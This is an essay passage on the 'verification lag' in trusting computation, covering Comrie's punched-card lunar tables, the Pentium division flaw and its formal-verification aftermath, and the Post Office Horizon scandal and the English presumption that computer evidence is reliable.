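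The machines also made some mistakes harder to discover. *Furor arithmeticus* notes that commercial arithmometers had made many extensive tables unnecessary. Thousands of people used the same printed table, so if one reader found an error, everyone could correct their copy. But usually only one person used a sum done on an arithmometer, so if a clerk entered a 6 for a 5, no reader elsewhere would notice and publish a correction.

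Meanwhile, skill at arithmetic was losing prestige. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet had a famous calculating prodigy compete with four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers. Scientists were slower than offices to buy machines, and a 1933 French survey found that scientific work still relied mainly on mental arithmetic, pen and paper, and tables.

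### The Moon on half a million cards

Leslie Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer who joined the Nautical Almanac Office in the mid-1920s and soon ran it, wanted to eliminate logarithms from its work. He studied the machines that manufacturers sold to banks and shops, looking for scientific uses the manufacturers had not thought of, rather than trying to build a special engine.

The Moon was Comrie's largest job. To find its position for one date, a human computer had to add up figures from many of the 180 tables that the astronomer Ernest Brown had published in 1919. In 1928 Comrie proposed to put the figures on punched cards and hire a Hollerith tabulator, a machine that businesses used to add up numbers from such cards. In his estimate, which Daston found in the archives, six months' hire would cost about £264, the cards £100, wages £234 and electricity £9, for a total of £607. The old method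 cost £500 a year.

Comrie argued that later savings would justify the higher cost. Each figure needed punching only once, and the staff could then sort the cards into new combinations for as many dates as they liked. When the machine had added all the cards for one date, it printed the total, cleared itself and went on to the next. His staff punched 20 million holes in half a million cards and calculated the main terms of the Moon's motion up to 2000. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* quotes his later cost figures of less than £1,500 with the machines and about £6,000 by hand. Comrie was an enthusiast for the method, but enthusiasm alone can't explain so large a gap. When Brown came to watch, the machine was adding 20 or 30 of his figures a second, and Comrie remembered Brown's "ecstasies of rapture".

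The new methods needed far more planning. Comrie told the Admiralty that previously one simply asked a Mr Doaken to "Do the Moon Transit", and four or five months later he handed over pages ready for the printer. Now six or seven people shared that job and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30% of the whole calculation. Two new employees, Miss Stocks and Miss Burroughs, each needed three months of private tuition from Comrie. The office was a year behind schedule when he wrote this, although he estimated that the new methods were at least 20% cheaper.

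Some of the saving came from wages. The office replaced many of its well-paid computers, who had often worked at home, with young unmarried women who worked under supervision, because the machines were too expensive to leave the building.

Comrie also showed that Airy had been wrong about the almanac, at least in the long run. An American adding machine, the Burroughs Class 11, turned out to be "really a difference engine", and in 1931 it produced 1.2 million entries for his tables. It did not do everything Babbage had wanted, because a printer still had to set the almanac in type and someone still had to check the proofs. The office trusted only the Daniels brothers, two of its staff, to do the checking, and Comrie considered both men too set in their ways to use the machines.

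### What the operators had to watch

The French railways were introducing similar machines at the same time. Georges Bolle, the head of accounting at the Paris-Lyon-Méditerranée company, summed up his experience as "First organize, then mechanize". Bolle believed strongly in efficiency, but he thought nobody could punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or more than fourteen days in a row each month.

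The 1931 study of railway operators by the psychologists J.-M. Lahy and S. Korngold helps to explain why. Each calculation took sixteen steps, from inserting the paper to clearing the figures. With practice the movements became automatic, but operators had to check constantly, so their minds could not wander as a typist's could. Lahy and Korngold concluded that no one could keep up such attention for long without rest.

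Daston concludes from such evidence that calculating machines did not eliminate the effort of attention but "simply displaced these mental exertions to other tasks and people". This is convincing as a description of an hour's work, but less so as an account of how much attention each result required. Comrie's Burroughs machine performed 6 million operations in 1931, running eight hours a day, which is about 2,500 an hour if it ran 300 days a year. One of Prony's workers did perhaps 1,000 additions in a day. The three women who shared the Burroughs never worked at it for more than two hours without a break, or more than four hours a day. They probably found those hours as tiring as Prony's workers had found theirs, but each hour produced many times more figures.

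The workers also had to pay attention to different things. Prony's workers had to watch their own arithmetic, where most of the mistakes in Taylor's table had arisen. By 1930 the machines did the arithmetic well, and the most common danger was that someone would enter the wrong numbers. Comrie expected a first-class operator to punch 300 cards an hour, which meant more than three holes a second. If his staff got only one hole in 10,000 wrong, the Moon cards contained 2,000 wrong holes. Comrie used some cards 20 times, so one wrong hole could spoil the Moon's position on 20 different dates.

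### Checking the cards and the machines

Comrie's office already had a good way to catch a wrong card: differencing, or subtracting each result from the next. The Moon's position changes smoothly from one date to the next, and the same cards never came together twice, so a wrong card would cause an isolated jump that showed up in the differences. Comrie's favourite desk calculator, the Brunsviga-Dupla, could even do the subtractions, with a second register that allowed it to take the second differences of a finished table. His colleague T. C. Hudson had earlier found a way of feeding figures through an adding machine twice that exposed any mistake in the addition at once.

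Comrie also chose his mathematics partly for ease of checking. Statisticians such as Karl Pearson liked to fill the gaps in a table with Lagrange's formula, which calculates each missing value directly from the entries around it. Comrie preferred methods based on differences, partly because Lagrange's formula could leave errors undetected. Wallace Eckert, who ran a punched-card laboratory at Columbia University, sometimes chose differences for the same reason. De Mol and Durand-Richard quote his 1940 textbook: "The machines are not infallible, so numerical checks must be provided." By contrast, a 1936 New Zealand newspaper report, the Post's *Handling Figures*, credited Comrie's machines with "absolute accuracy".

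An insurance company could use differences to check a table of premiums by age, because the premiums rise smoothly. A day's payments follow no regular pattern, so offices needed other checks for such figures, and three became common.

The most thorough check was to punch everything twice. A second operator retyped the same documents on a machine that stopped whenever a key did not match the hole in the card. This doubled the labour of punching. It caught nearly all typing slips, but it did nothing about a wrong figure on the original document, and little about a badly written 7 that both operators read as a 1.

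Proof totals took much less work. Before sending a batch of documents for punching, a clerk added up the amounts, and afterwards the tabulator added up the cards. Suppose the payments were £12, £45 and £30, which make £87. If the operator punched 54 for 45, the cards would add up to £96. The difference of 9 suggests swapped digits, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. But a proof total misses some mistakes. If the operator credited the £12 and £45 payments to each other's customers, the total would still be £87, but both accounts would be wrong.

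A test sum, a calculation with a known answer that the user ran before starting work, checked the machine instead of the operator. For example, adding 1 to 99,999,999 makes every wheel carry to the next, which would expose a stuck carrying mechanism. The test would not reveal a fault that appeared only with other digits or one that developed afterward.

It is hard to say when offices made these checks routine. Bookkeepers had balanced one total against another for centuries, so the idea behind proof totals was already available, and a company that had used it with pen and paper had little reason to stop when it bought a machine. The railway operators of 1931 checked their own entries as they worked, but it is unclear whether anyone else checked them afterwards. The verification lag for ordinary office work could therefore have been anything from zero to several decades, and it probably varied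 by company. For the almanac it stayed close to zero, because Comrie had inherited the difference test and the habit of using it, and he chose machines and formulas that kept the test working.

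## Arithmetic inside electronic computers and the Pentium flaw

Mathematicians worried about the accuracy of electronic computers before many people relied on them. A machine that keeps ten digits has to round almost every product and quotient. The computers planned in the 1940s would do this millions of times in one calculation, with nobody looking at the intermediate results. Each rounding changes a number slightly, but later steps can magnify the change.

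Two equations are enough to show how:

$$0.0001x + y = 1, \qquad x + y = 2$$

The solution is very close to x = 1 and y = 1. Suppose a machine that keeps three digits solves the equations by elimination, the method taught in schools. It multiplies the first equation by 10,000 and subtracts the second, which removes x and leaves 9,999y = 9,998. The machine rounds both numbers to 10,000, so y = 1. Putting this into the first equation gives 0.0001x = 0, so x = 0. Rounding changed each number by at most about 0.02%, yet x is completely wrong. If the machine had used the second equation to remove x from the first, it would have found x = 1 and y = 1.

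In 1943 the American statistician Harold Hotelling published an estimate that the error in solving equations by elimination could roughly quadruple with each equation, so anyone solving n equations should keep about 0.6n extra digits. A hundred equations would need 60 extra digits, and desk calculators had eight or ten in all. According to Urschel's *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, John von Neumann, one of the architects of the modern computer, was also pessimistic at first but changed his mind within about a year.

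Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, treated rounding as "noise" that enters a calculation afresh at every multiplication and division. They expected a typical problem on the coming machines to take about ten million multiplications. If each product is off by up to half a unit in the last digit, the sum of ten million products could be off by five million units. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by only about 900. Von Neumann and Goldstine used the pessimistic kind of estimate almost throughout, and still found that large problems would usually lose far fewer digits than Hotelling's rule implied:

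| Number of equations | Extra digits under Hotelling's rule | Digits lost according to von Neumann and Goldstine |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 12 |

Urschel notes that they proved elimination reliable only for one well-behaved class of equations. But in 1948 Turing reported that L. Fox had used the method in practice and found no exponential build-up of errors.

### The right answer to a nearby question

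James Wilkinson, a British mathematician who worked on early computers, published a fuller analysis in 1961. He asked which problem a computed answer solved exactly and how close that problem was to the original, instead of how far the answer was from the true one. In the example above, x = 1 and y = 1 is the exact solution if the first equation ends in 1.0001 instead of 1. If the 1 came from a measurement, it was probably off by more than 0.0001 anyway. The bad answer, x = 0 and y = 1, is exact only if the second equation is changed to x + y = 1, or some equally large change is made.

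Hammarling and Higham write that Wilkinson developed this idea, now called backward error analysis, after he put computed answers back into the original problems and found that they fitted remarkably well. He credited von Neumann and Goldstine with the first analysis of this kind, though he said their paper was not easy to read.

Substituting an answer back into the equations also takes much less computation than finding it. Solving 1,000 equations by elimination takes about 670 million operations, while checking the answer by substitution takes about 2 million. But an answer that nearly satisfies the equations can still be far from the true one. Take the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, whose solution is x = 1 and y = 1. The numbers x = 2 and y = 0 satisfy the first exactly and miss the second by only 0.0001. Turing's paper introduced the condition number, which measures how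 much a small change in the problem could change the answer.

A fast version of elimination can go badly wrong in the worst case, but specialists believe such cases are extremely rare, so most software now uses it. In Urschel's example of its usual accuracy, a computer solved 1,000 equations with random coefficients in a hundredth of a second, rounding as it went. Solving them without rounding took nearly 40 minutes, and the two solutions agreed to about 12 digits.

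The verification lag for rounding was therefore close to zero. When scientists began to rely on computers to solve large sets of equations, they already had a theory of the errors and could check any answer by substitution. However, the theory assumed that the machine performed each operation correctly, apart from rounding.

### Division with holes in the table

In 1985 that assumption became part of an industry standard, IEEE 754, which requires the result of each basic operation to be accurate to the last digit kept. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, occasionally gave less accurate results than this when dividing.

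In long division, the slow part is finding each digit of the answer. The Pentium used a faster method, called SRT after its three inventors. It allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct one that was slightly too large. To divide 851 by 37, for example, one could wrongly start with 3 tens instead of 2. Subtracting 1,110 leaves −259, which is −7 times 37, so the answer is 30 − 7 = 23. Because each digit only has to be roughly right, the chip can look it up in a table using just the first few digits of the remainder and the divisor.

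The Pentium worked in base 4, with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and its table had 2,048 entries. If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the digit from the table, the next remainder is

$$p_{\text{next}} = 4(p - qd).$$

Even if every remaining digit is a 2, together they can account for only 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor, so the remainder must never exceed that. When the remainder is just below this limit, the correct digit is 2, which keeps the next remainder within the limit. Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that if the table supplies 0 instead, the next remainder is almost four times the limit and no later digits can make up for it.

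Some entries in the Pentium's division table were 0 where they should have been 2. Intel said that a faulty script had left out a few entries when copying the table to the chip, and the accepted number was five. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope, worked out the whole table from its transistors, and found 16 missing entries. Five of them cause wrong answers, and by coincidence no division ever reaches the other 11.

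Shirriff thinks the cause was a mathematical mistake. The chip cut off the end of the remainder before using it to look up a digit in the table, so the lookup could land one row too low. The designers had to allow for this when they drew the boundaries between digits, but they moved the top boundary down by one row when it should not have moved. The missing entries lie along that boundary, a pattern that a copying error would be unlikely to produce. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel chip, blamed a faulty proof that engineers could safely shrink a table taken from the older 486 chip, but Shirriff points out that the 486 had no such table.

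The Pentium contained a circuit that tested the table by comparing a checksum of its entries with the expected value. This test would have exposed almost any manufacturing defect, but flawed Pentiums passed it because their tables held exactly the values Intel intended.

The best-known wrong answer is this one:

| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449… |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739069… |

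Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, used a list of divisions the Pentium had gotten wrong to predict another. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer store to try the division on one, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. The Pentium's answer is off by about 61 parts per million.

Multiplying the divisor by the answer exposes the error. The product should be 4,195,835, but the Pentium's answer gives a number 256 too small. MathWorks, which makes the mathematical software MATLAB, considered adding this check to every division but chose a faster fix. The fix tested for risky divisors and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This avoids the missing entries without changing the correct answer.

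### One calculation on two machines

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was studying twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. He wanted to add up their reciprocals (1/11, 1/13 and so on), which required billions of divisions. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes several checks he built into his program. The program compared its counts of primes with published values and calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's division circuit and once to more digits with whole-number arithmetic.

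On June 13, 1994, one of Nicely's counts disagreed with the published value. He searched about 3,000 lines of his code and found that his compiler, the software that turned the code into machine instructions, was making mistakes, which he thought explained the problem. In October, after he had rewritten the program, a Pentium and an older 486 gave sums that differed by far more than rounding could explain.

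Comparing the two methods on the Pentium had not revealed the error. The whole-number program also made slight use of the faulty division circuit, so its answers were wrong too, and the two sets of results differed by less than Nicely expected from rounding. The error became obvious only in the comparison with a different processor.

Nicely traced the error to the numbers 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. He then ruled out the compiler, the motherboard and the circuits connecting the computer's parts, and tried the calculation on a third Pentium in an office supply store. He told Intel on October 24 and emailed other Pentium users on October 30 after getting no useful reply. Intel's engineers had already found the flaw in the middle of the year and corrected the design for future chips without telling customers.

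### Once in 27,000 years, or every 24 days

Intel calculated that one in 9 billion random divisions would give a wrong result. It assumed that a spreadsheet user did 1,000 divisions a day and concluded that the user would get an error about once in 27,000 years.

IBM Research (1994) objected that the numbers in spreadsheets are not random. For example, when a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, it may get a number very slightly below 3. In binary, such a number contains a long run of 1s, the pattern that makes a divisor risky. IBM estimated one error per 100 million divisions and 4.2 million divisions a day, or one error every 24 days.

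Combining the assumptions shows where the disagreement came from:

| Error rate | 1,000 divisions a day | 4.2 million divisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion | about 25,000 years | about 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million | about 270 years | 24 days |

Intel's and IBM's estimates of the error rate differed by a factor of 90, but their estimates of how much dividing people did differed by a factor of 4,200. IBM also made a competing processor. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist with no chip to sell, found that the rate depended on the use, ranging from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications.

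Nicely sided with Intel because about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year and none had noticed anything. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a spreadsheet figure with a wrong fifth digit looks much like a correct one. He had better evidence from his college, which deliberately kept flawed chips in two public computers. He offered a reward to anyone who encountered the error in ordinary work, and nobody claimed it in five years. The makers of the mathematical program Mathematica ran their large set of routine tests and also found no natural case, according to *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018). IBM's figure was probably far too high for most people, though neither company could tell particular customers their risk.

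Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who convinced it they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12, and about a week later Intel agreed to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million. Nicely thought correcting the flaw was not worth more than $100 million, and Shirriff also considers the expense out of proportion. But Intel had asked customers to accept a probability they could not check, while anyone with a spreadsheet could confirm in seconds that the chip divided wrongly.

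### Why random tests were likely to miss it

If one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, the chance that N random tests all give the right answer is about

$$e^{-N/9{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

A billion tests would miss the flaw nine times out of ten, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 27 billion. Before the first chips existed, Intel could only simulate the design on other computers. If a simulator did 100 divisions a second, 27 billion would take more than eight years. A finished Pentium could do them in about five hours, but someone would have had to think to run that many and check every answer by another method.

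The error was hard to find because divisions rarely reached the table's five bad entries. If a long division of about 32 steps had been equally likely to use any of the 2,048 entries at each step, roughly one in 13 would have gone wrong. Edelman shows that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and no earlier than the ninth step. The divisor must also fall in one of five of the table's 16 columns and have six 1s in a row at the fifth to tenth binary places. Only about one divisor in 200 meets these conditions. Random tests confined to those divisors would have hit an error about once in 44 million divisions, making the flaw much easier to find than with tests across all divisors.

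Edelman mentions a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that improved the odds in a similar way, by choosing numbers close to the boundaries in the table. Someone has to suspect the boundaries to write such a program. Pratt points out that engineers who try to test every entry will not write a test for one they believe no division can reach.

### Proving that a chip can divide

Thomas Nicely estimated that there are about 2 × 10⁴⁷ pairs of numbers a Pentium could divide, far too many for anyone to test. A proof can cover them all, and IEEE 754 had already defined the correct answer for each one.

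Intel's rival AMD was developing its own Pentium-class chip, the K5, which divided by a different method. It approximated the reciprocal of the divisor, used this to find four large digits of the answer, and added them up. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel*, proved that the core of this method was correct. A program called ACL2 checked the proof, much as proof assistants now check theorems for mathematicians. Lynch had designed the division method himself, but ACL2 was unlikely to miss an error just because he had.

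The proof treated division as a series of additions and multiplications and assumed that the chip did those correctly, so it covered the division algorithm but not the circuits that carried it out. Similarly, a proof of the SRT method alone would not have prevented the Pentium flaw, because the method was sound and the mistake was in Intel's table.

Later work at AMD came closer to the hardware. David Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* reports that his analysis of the K5's square root instruction led AMD to change the chip's internal program. His *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* covered multiplication, division and square roots in a later AMD processor, the K7, at the register-transfer level. A register-transfer description details how the chip's logic moves and changes bits, and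 engineers produce the physical layout from it. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* reports that AMD also used a program to translate these descriptions into the language of ACL2. This reduced the risk of proving a theorem about a model that differed from the real design.

Slides from Oracle (2016) associate Intel with another technique, symbolic trajectory evaluation. It feeds a circuit symbols that can stand for either 0 or 1, rather than the particular values used in ordinary simulation, so a single run covers every combination. The work grows quickly with the size of the circuit, so engineers have to split a large operation such as division into stages and prove separately that the stages fit together.

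The verification lag for the Pentium was about a year and a half, ending with Nicely's comparison in October 1994. For processor division in general, the lag was at least seven years if an adequate check has to cover every pair of numbers. Intel had built this kind of arithmetic into its main processors since 1989, and sold it on separate chips before that, while AMD's first proof dates from 1996. However, ordinary testing seems to have been good enough for most earlier chips.

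Proofs about a design cannot rule out faults in the physical chip. Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors multiplied wrongly only at certain temperatures, voltages and speeds, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Such proofs also don't cover the rest of the computer. After the Pentium affair, Nicely ran into more than fifty other machine errors, including ones caused by faulty memory chips and disks. In several cases he suspected nothing until a second machine gave a different result.

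## The Post Office's Horizon system and the law on computer evidence

In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and kept running. Subpostmasters, who were largely self-employed, ran most of Britain's post office branches. They saw only their own screens and printouts, and had no test for Horizon like the one available to Pentium users, who could check a division by multiplying the answer back.

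Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If Horizon's figure was £40,000 and the branch held £36,000, the £4,000 difference could be due to theft, a pension paid out twice, or an error in Horizon's figure. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, so someone should first have established whether there was a loss and who had caused it. In practice, the Post Office took Horizon's figure as the answer to both questions, delegating to the system both the bookkeeping and the judgment that a particular person owed money.

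The Post Office's auditors counted the cash again and compared it with the same Horizon figure, so they did not provide an independent check. Recounting the cash could expose a miscount, but it could not reveal a mistake in Horizon's figure.

From 2005, subpostmasters also could not record in the system that they disputed a shortfall. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay it or agree to pay it later. Some who could not afford to declared cash they did not have and hoped the error would correct itself. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, could then charge them with false accounting, even if no money had ever been missing.

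### Section 69 and the advice to repeal it

Until 2000, a party relying on a computer-produced document in an English criminal court had to show that it met two conditions under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets them out. First, there had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking the document inaccurate because the computer had been used improperly. Second, the computer had to have been "operating properly" at all material times, or any fault had to be one that could not have affected the document.

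The courts required little proof that a computer was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1992), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were reliable, and held that an expert would rarely be necessary. But the section also let defendants raise technical objections. In 1997 the Lords heard two drink-driving cases in which the clock in a breath-testing machine was more than an hour out, though nobody had shown that this affected its measurement of alcohol. They upheld the convictions, and Lord Hoffmann remarked that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly.

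The Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a consultation paper from the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, had by then proposed repealing section 69 without replacing it. The Crown Prosecution Service favoured repeal, and in July 1995 the Post Office told the Commission that section 69 was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

The Commission's final report in 1997 gave four main reasons for repealing section 69. The section did not deal with the main causes of error, because most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from wrong data people had typed in. Computers were becoming too complex, and too often linked in networks, for anyone to certify that they had worked properly. Someone who received a printout from another organisation's computer might know nothing about that computer. The section was also inconsistent,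 since it applied to a printout offered as evidence but not to one an expert had used to form an opinion. The Commission thought courts could rely on an old presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers and traffic lights, were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The third and fourth reasons were good. The second could equally support more caution, since a system too complex for its operator to certify is also too complex for a defendant to find faults in. The first was a factual claim, and the Pentium had provided a counterexample less than three years earlier, because its wrong answers were neither obvious nor caused by wrong data. Christie (2023) compares the consultation paper and the final report with the specialist literature they cited, and argues that the Commission misread it.

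Parliament followed the advice in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while Horizon was reaching branches across the country. According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, courts would presume that a computer system had worked properly unless there was evidence that it might not have. The party relying on the system would then have to prove that it had.

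### Who had to find the fault

Presuming that a computer worked correctly can be balanced when both sides are able to examine it. In a Horizon case, the Post Office produced a printout showing a shortfall, and the court presumed it was correct. The Post Office had to prove that Horizon had worked only after the defendant pointed to some evidence that it might have gone wrong.

Most of the evidence that could have met the second step belonged to Fujitsu. Its engineers recorded faults in a Known Error Log and individual incidents in another set of records. Subpostmasters had access to neither, and few can have known they existed. Computer Weekly writes that the burden of saying how the computer was unreliable fell on "the party without access to the system". The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for a branch's archived transactions, but its contract covered only about 720 requests a year and it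 had to pay for more.

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had repeatedly called for help as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him, and he defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 a judge held that Castleton had signed the accounts and therefore had to show that they were wrong. He could not, and the court ordered him to pay about £26,000 plus the Post Office's costs of £321,000. Section 69 would not have applied to this civil case, and Parliament had removed a similar rule for civil courts in 1995.

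Seema Misra, who ran the branch in West Byfleet, had both a lawyer and a computing expert when she stood trial for theft in October 2010. Her side asked repeatedly for Fujitsu's data and got only part of it. Fujitsu and Post Office staff had met that year about a newly discovered fault that made some branches' accounts wrong. Their notes listed the risks of letting the fault become widely known, including its possible effect on court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. Nobody told Misra's defence about the fault. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant.

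Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite conflicting evidence, may have made juries more willing to trust Horizon. But even sceptical jurors could not have considered faults that nobody had disclosed.

### What the High Court found

Getting Horizon examined in court took 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates and backed by a company that funds lawsuits. Even then, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log. The claimants' expert eventually had about 200,000 incident records to search. The two sides' experts agreed that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had probably caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

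The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), by Mr Justice Fraser, goes through this evidence, and the High Court's *Appendix 2 Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults with the years in which branches experienced them. Four of them show how different the causes were:

| Fault | What went wrong | Branches known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | Counters in one branch stopped sharing records, so staff could enter the same transfer twice | at least 30 |
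| Receipts and payments mismatch | A discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts | about 60 |
| Suspense account | Entries from 2010 reappeared in the accounts of later years | 14 |
| Dalmellington | The screen seemed stuck, and each extra press of a key recorded the same delivery of cash again | 88 |

In the branch that gave the Dalmellington bug its name, Horizon recorded one delivery of £8,000 four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed the second fault in the table before Misra's trial. That fault broke a simple property test, that receipts and payments should match, but the branch got no warning and its accounts appeared to balance.

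Fraser found that the original Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found its replacement somewhat better, but it still had a significant number of bugs, and he did not think it deserved the confidence the Post Office had expressed in it. He considered the version introduced in 2017 far more robust. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon had been reliable all along to maintaining that the earth is flat.

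The judgment also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. For years the Post Office had told subpostmasters, journalists and politicians that nobody outside a branch could do this. In the original system, some of these entries looked as if someone in the branch had made them. So even where no bug was at work, a record under a subpostmaster's name did not prove who had made it.

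The Post Office's main statistical argument was that Horizon processed enormous numbers of transactions and got nearly all of them right. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence about the disputed ones. If Horizon had produced correct accounts 99.99% of the time, 14,000 branches closing their accounts once a month would still have had about 17 wrong accounts a year. Between 2000 and 2014 the Post Office prosecuted roughly one subpostmaster a week. If each of those 17 accounts had led to a prosecution, Horizon's errors would have caused about a third of the prosecutions.

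The verification lag for Horizon was about 19 years, from 2000, when most branches were coming to depend on it, to the judgment of December 2019. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, reported two of the bugs in 2013, but it never got all the documents it wanted, and the Post Office ended its work in 2015. Fujitsu's engineers had been finding and recording faults from the start, so the delay had little to do with technical difficulty. Horizon lacked a check by someone outside Fujitsu and the Post Office, both of which had reasons to defend the system.

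By the time independent checking happened, it also cost far more than Castleton's original shortfall of about £26,000. The Post Office settled with the claimants for £57.75 million a few days before the judgment, and about £46 million of that went on their legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, puts the Post Office's spending on its defence at over £100 million (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament).

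### More than 900 convictions

Between 1999 and 2015, courts relied on Horizon's data to convict more than 900 people of theft and false accounting. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of these convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable accounting system as a definite loss, and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof".

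At that pace the courts would have needed many more years, and some of those convicted had already died. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on May 24, 2024, and Scotland passed its own law. The Act applied to anyone whose case met certain conditions, such as the type of offence and the use of Horizon in the branch, regardless of whether that person had taken money. The government accepted that this would probably clear some people who were guilty. Because records had been lost and the surviving accounts were unreliable, often nobody could establish what had happened.

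The Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts the number of these prosecutions at about 100, and campaigners were still waiting for the department's reviews in July 2026.

A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and with compensation, in July 2025. Williams wrote that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026)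 tracks the government's progress on the inquiry's recommendations. The police said on November 30, 2026 that their investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

### Would section 69 have stopped it?

In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, proposed bringing back section 69, which had been repealed. Hansard records the argument, made in the debate, that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. Under section 69, the Post Office would at least have had to say something about Horizon's reliability before using its figures.

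Had section 69 remained in force, the Post Office would probably have found it easy to satisfy. If a store detective could vouch for a till, a Fujitsu employee could have vouched for Horizon. Fujitsu's witnesses went on doing so long after the repeal. Their standard statements declared that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the data, which was almost word for word what section 69 had required. One Fujitsu witness used the same formula in the 2019 trial, and Fraser was sharply critical when it emerged that this was the company's standard wording.

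Before Horizon, in the 1990s, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks on standalone computers. Beamish told the Lords that the program was faulty and that fewer than 30 people were seeking to clear their names. Some of their convictions date from when section 69 was in force. The Post Office was opposing the first appeal, and by November 2026 a third conviction had gone to the Court of Appeal. If the court decides that Capture made any convictions from when section 69 was in force unsafe, the section will have failed to prevent them.

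*The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* argues that neither section 69 nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. Both treat a computer like a speedometer, which is either working or broken. But a large program nearly always contains faults, and most of them show up only in unusual circumstances. Horizon could be working properly in 13,999 branches and wrongly adding £24,000 to the accounts of the other one. A court would learn more by asking whether any fault, known or plausible, could have produced the disputed figure.

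### The case for the presumption

The government's main argument for keeping the presumption has been that so many cases use computer evidence. In April 2024 a minister told the Lords that "Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent" and that changing the burden of proof could delay prosecutions. Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, quoted this in Hansard's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* and replied that evidence so widespread could hardly be above the law.

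The minister's concern about cost was reasonable. Most messages, phone records and bank statements are accurate, and both sides accept them. Prosecutors would spend a great deal if they had to call an engineer to confirm each one. Defendants with no real case could demand proof to cause delay, as some drivers had done with breath-testing machines. Defendants would also have to pay for proof when they wanted to use computer records themselves, such as phone data showing they were somewhere else.

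The Ministry of Justice has also argued that the presumption was not the main cause of the scandal. In a January 2025 press release, it blamed failures to question and disclose evidence, and it has pointed out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The ministry is partly right, because the Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and it broke that duty. But the presumption meant that the prosecution could win by disclosing nothing. If the prosecution had needed to prove that Horizon worked, hiding the error log would have been riskier, because a court could have asked to see it.

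### Attempts to replace it

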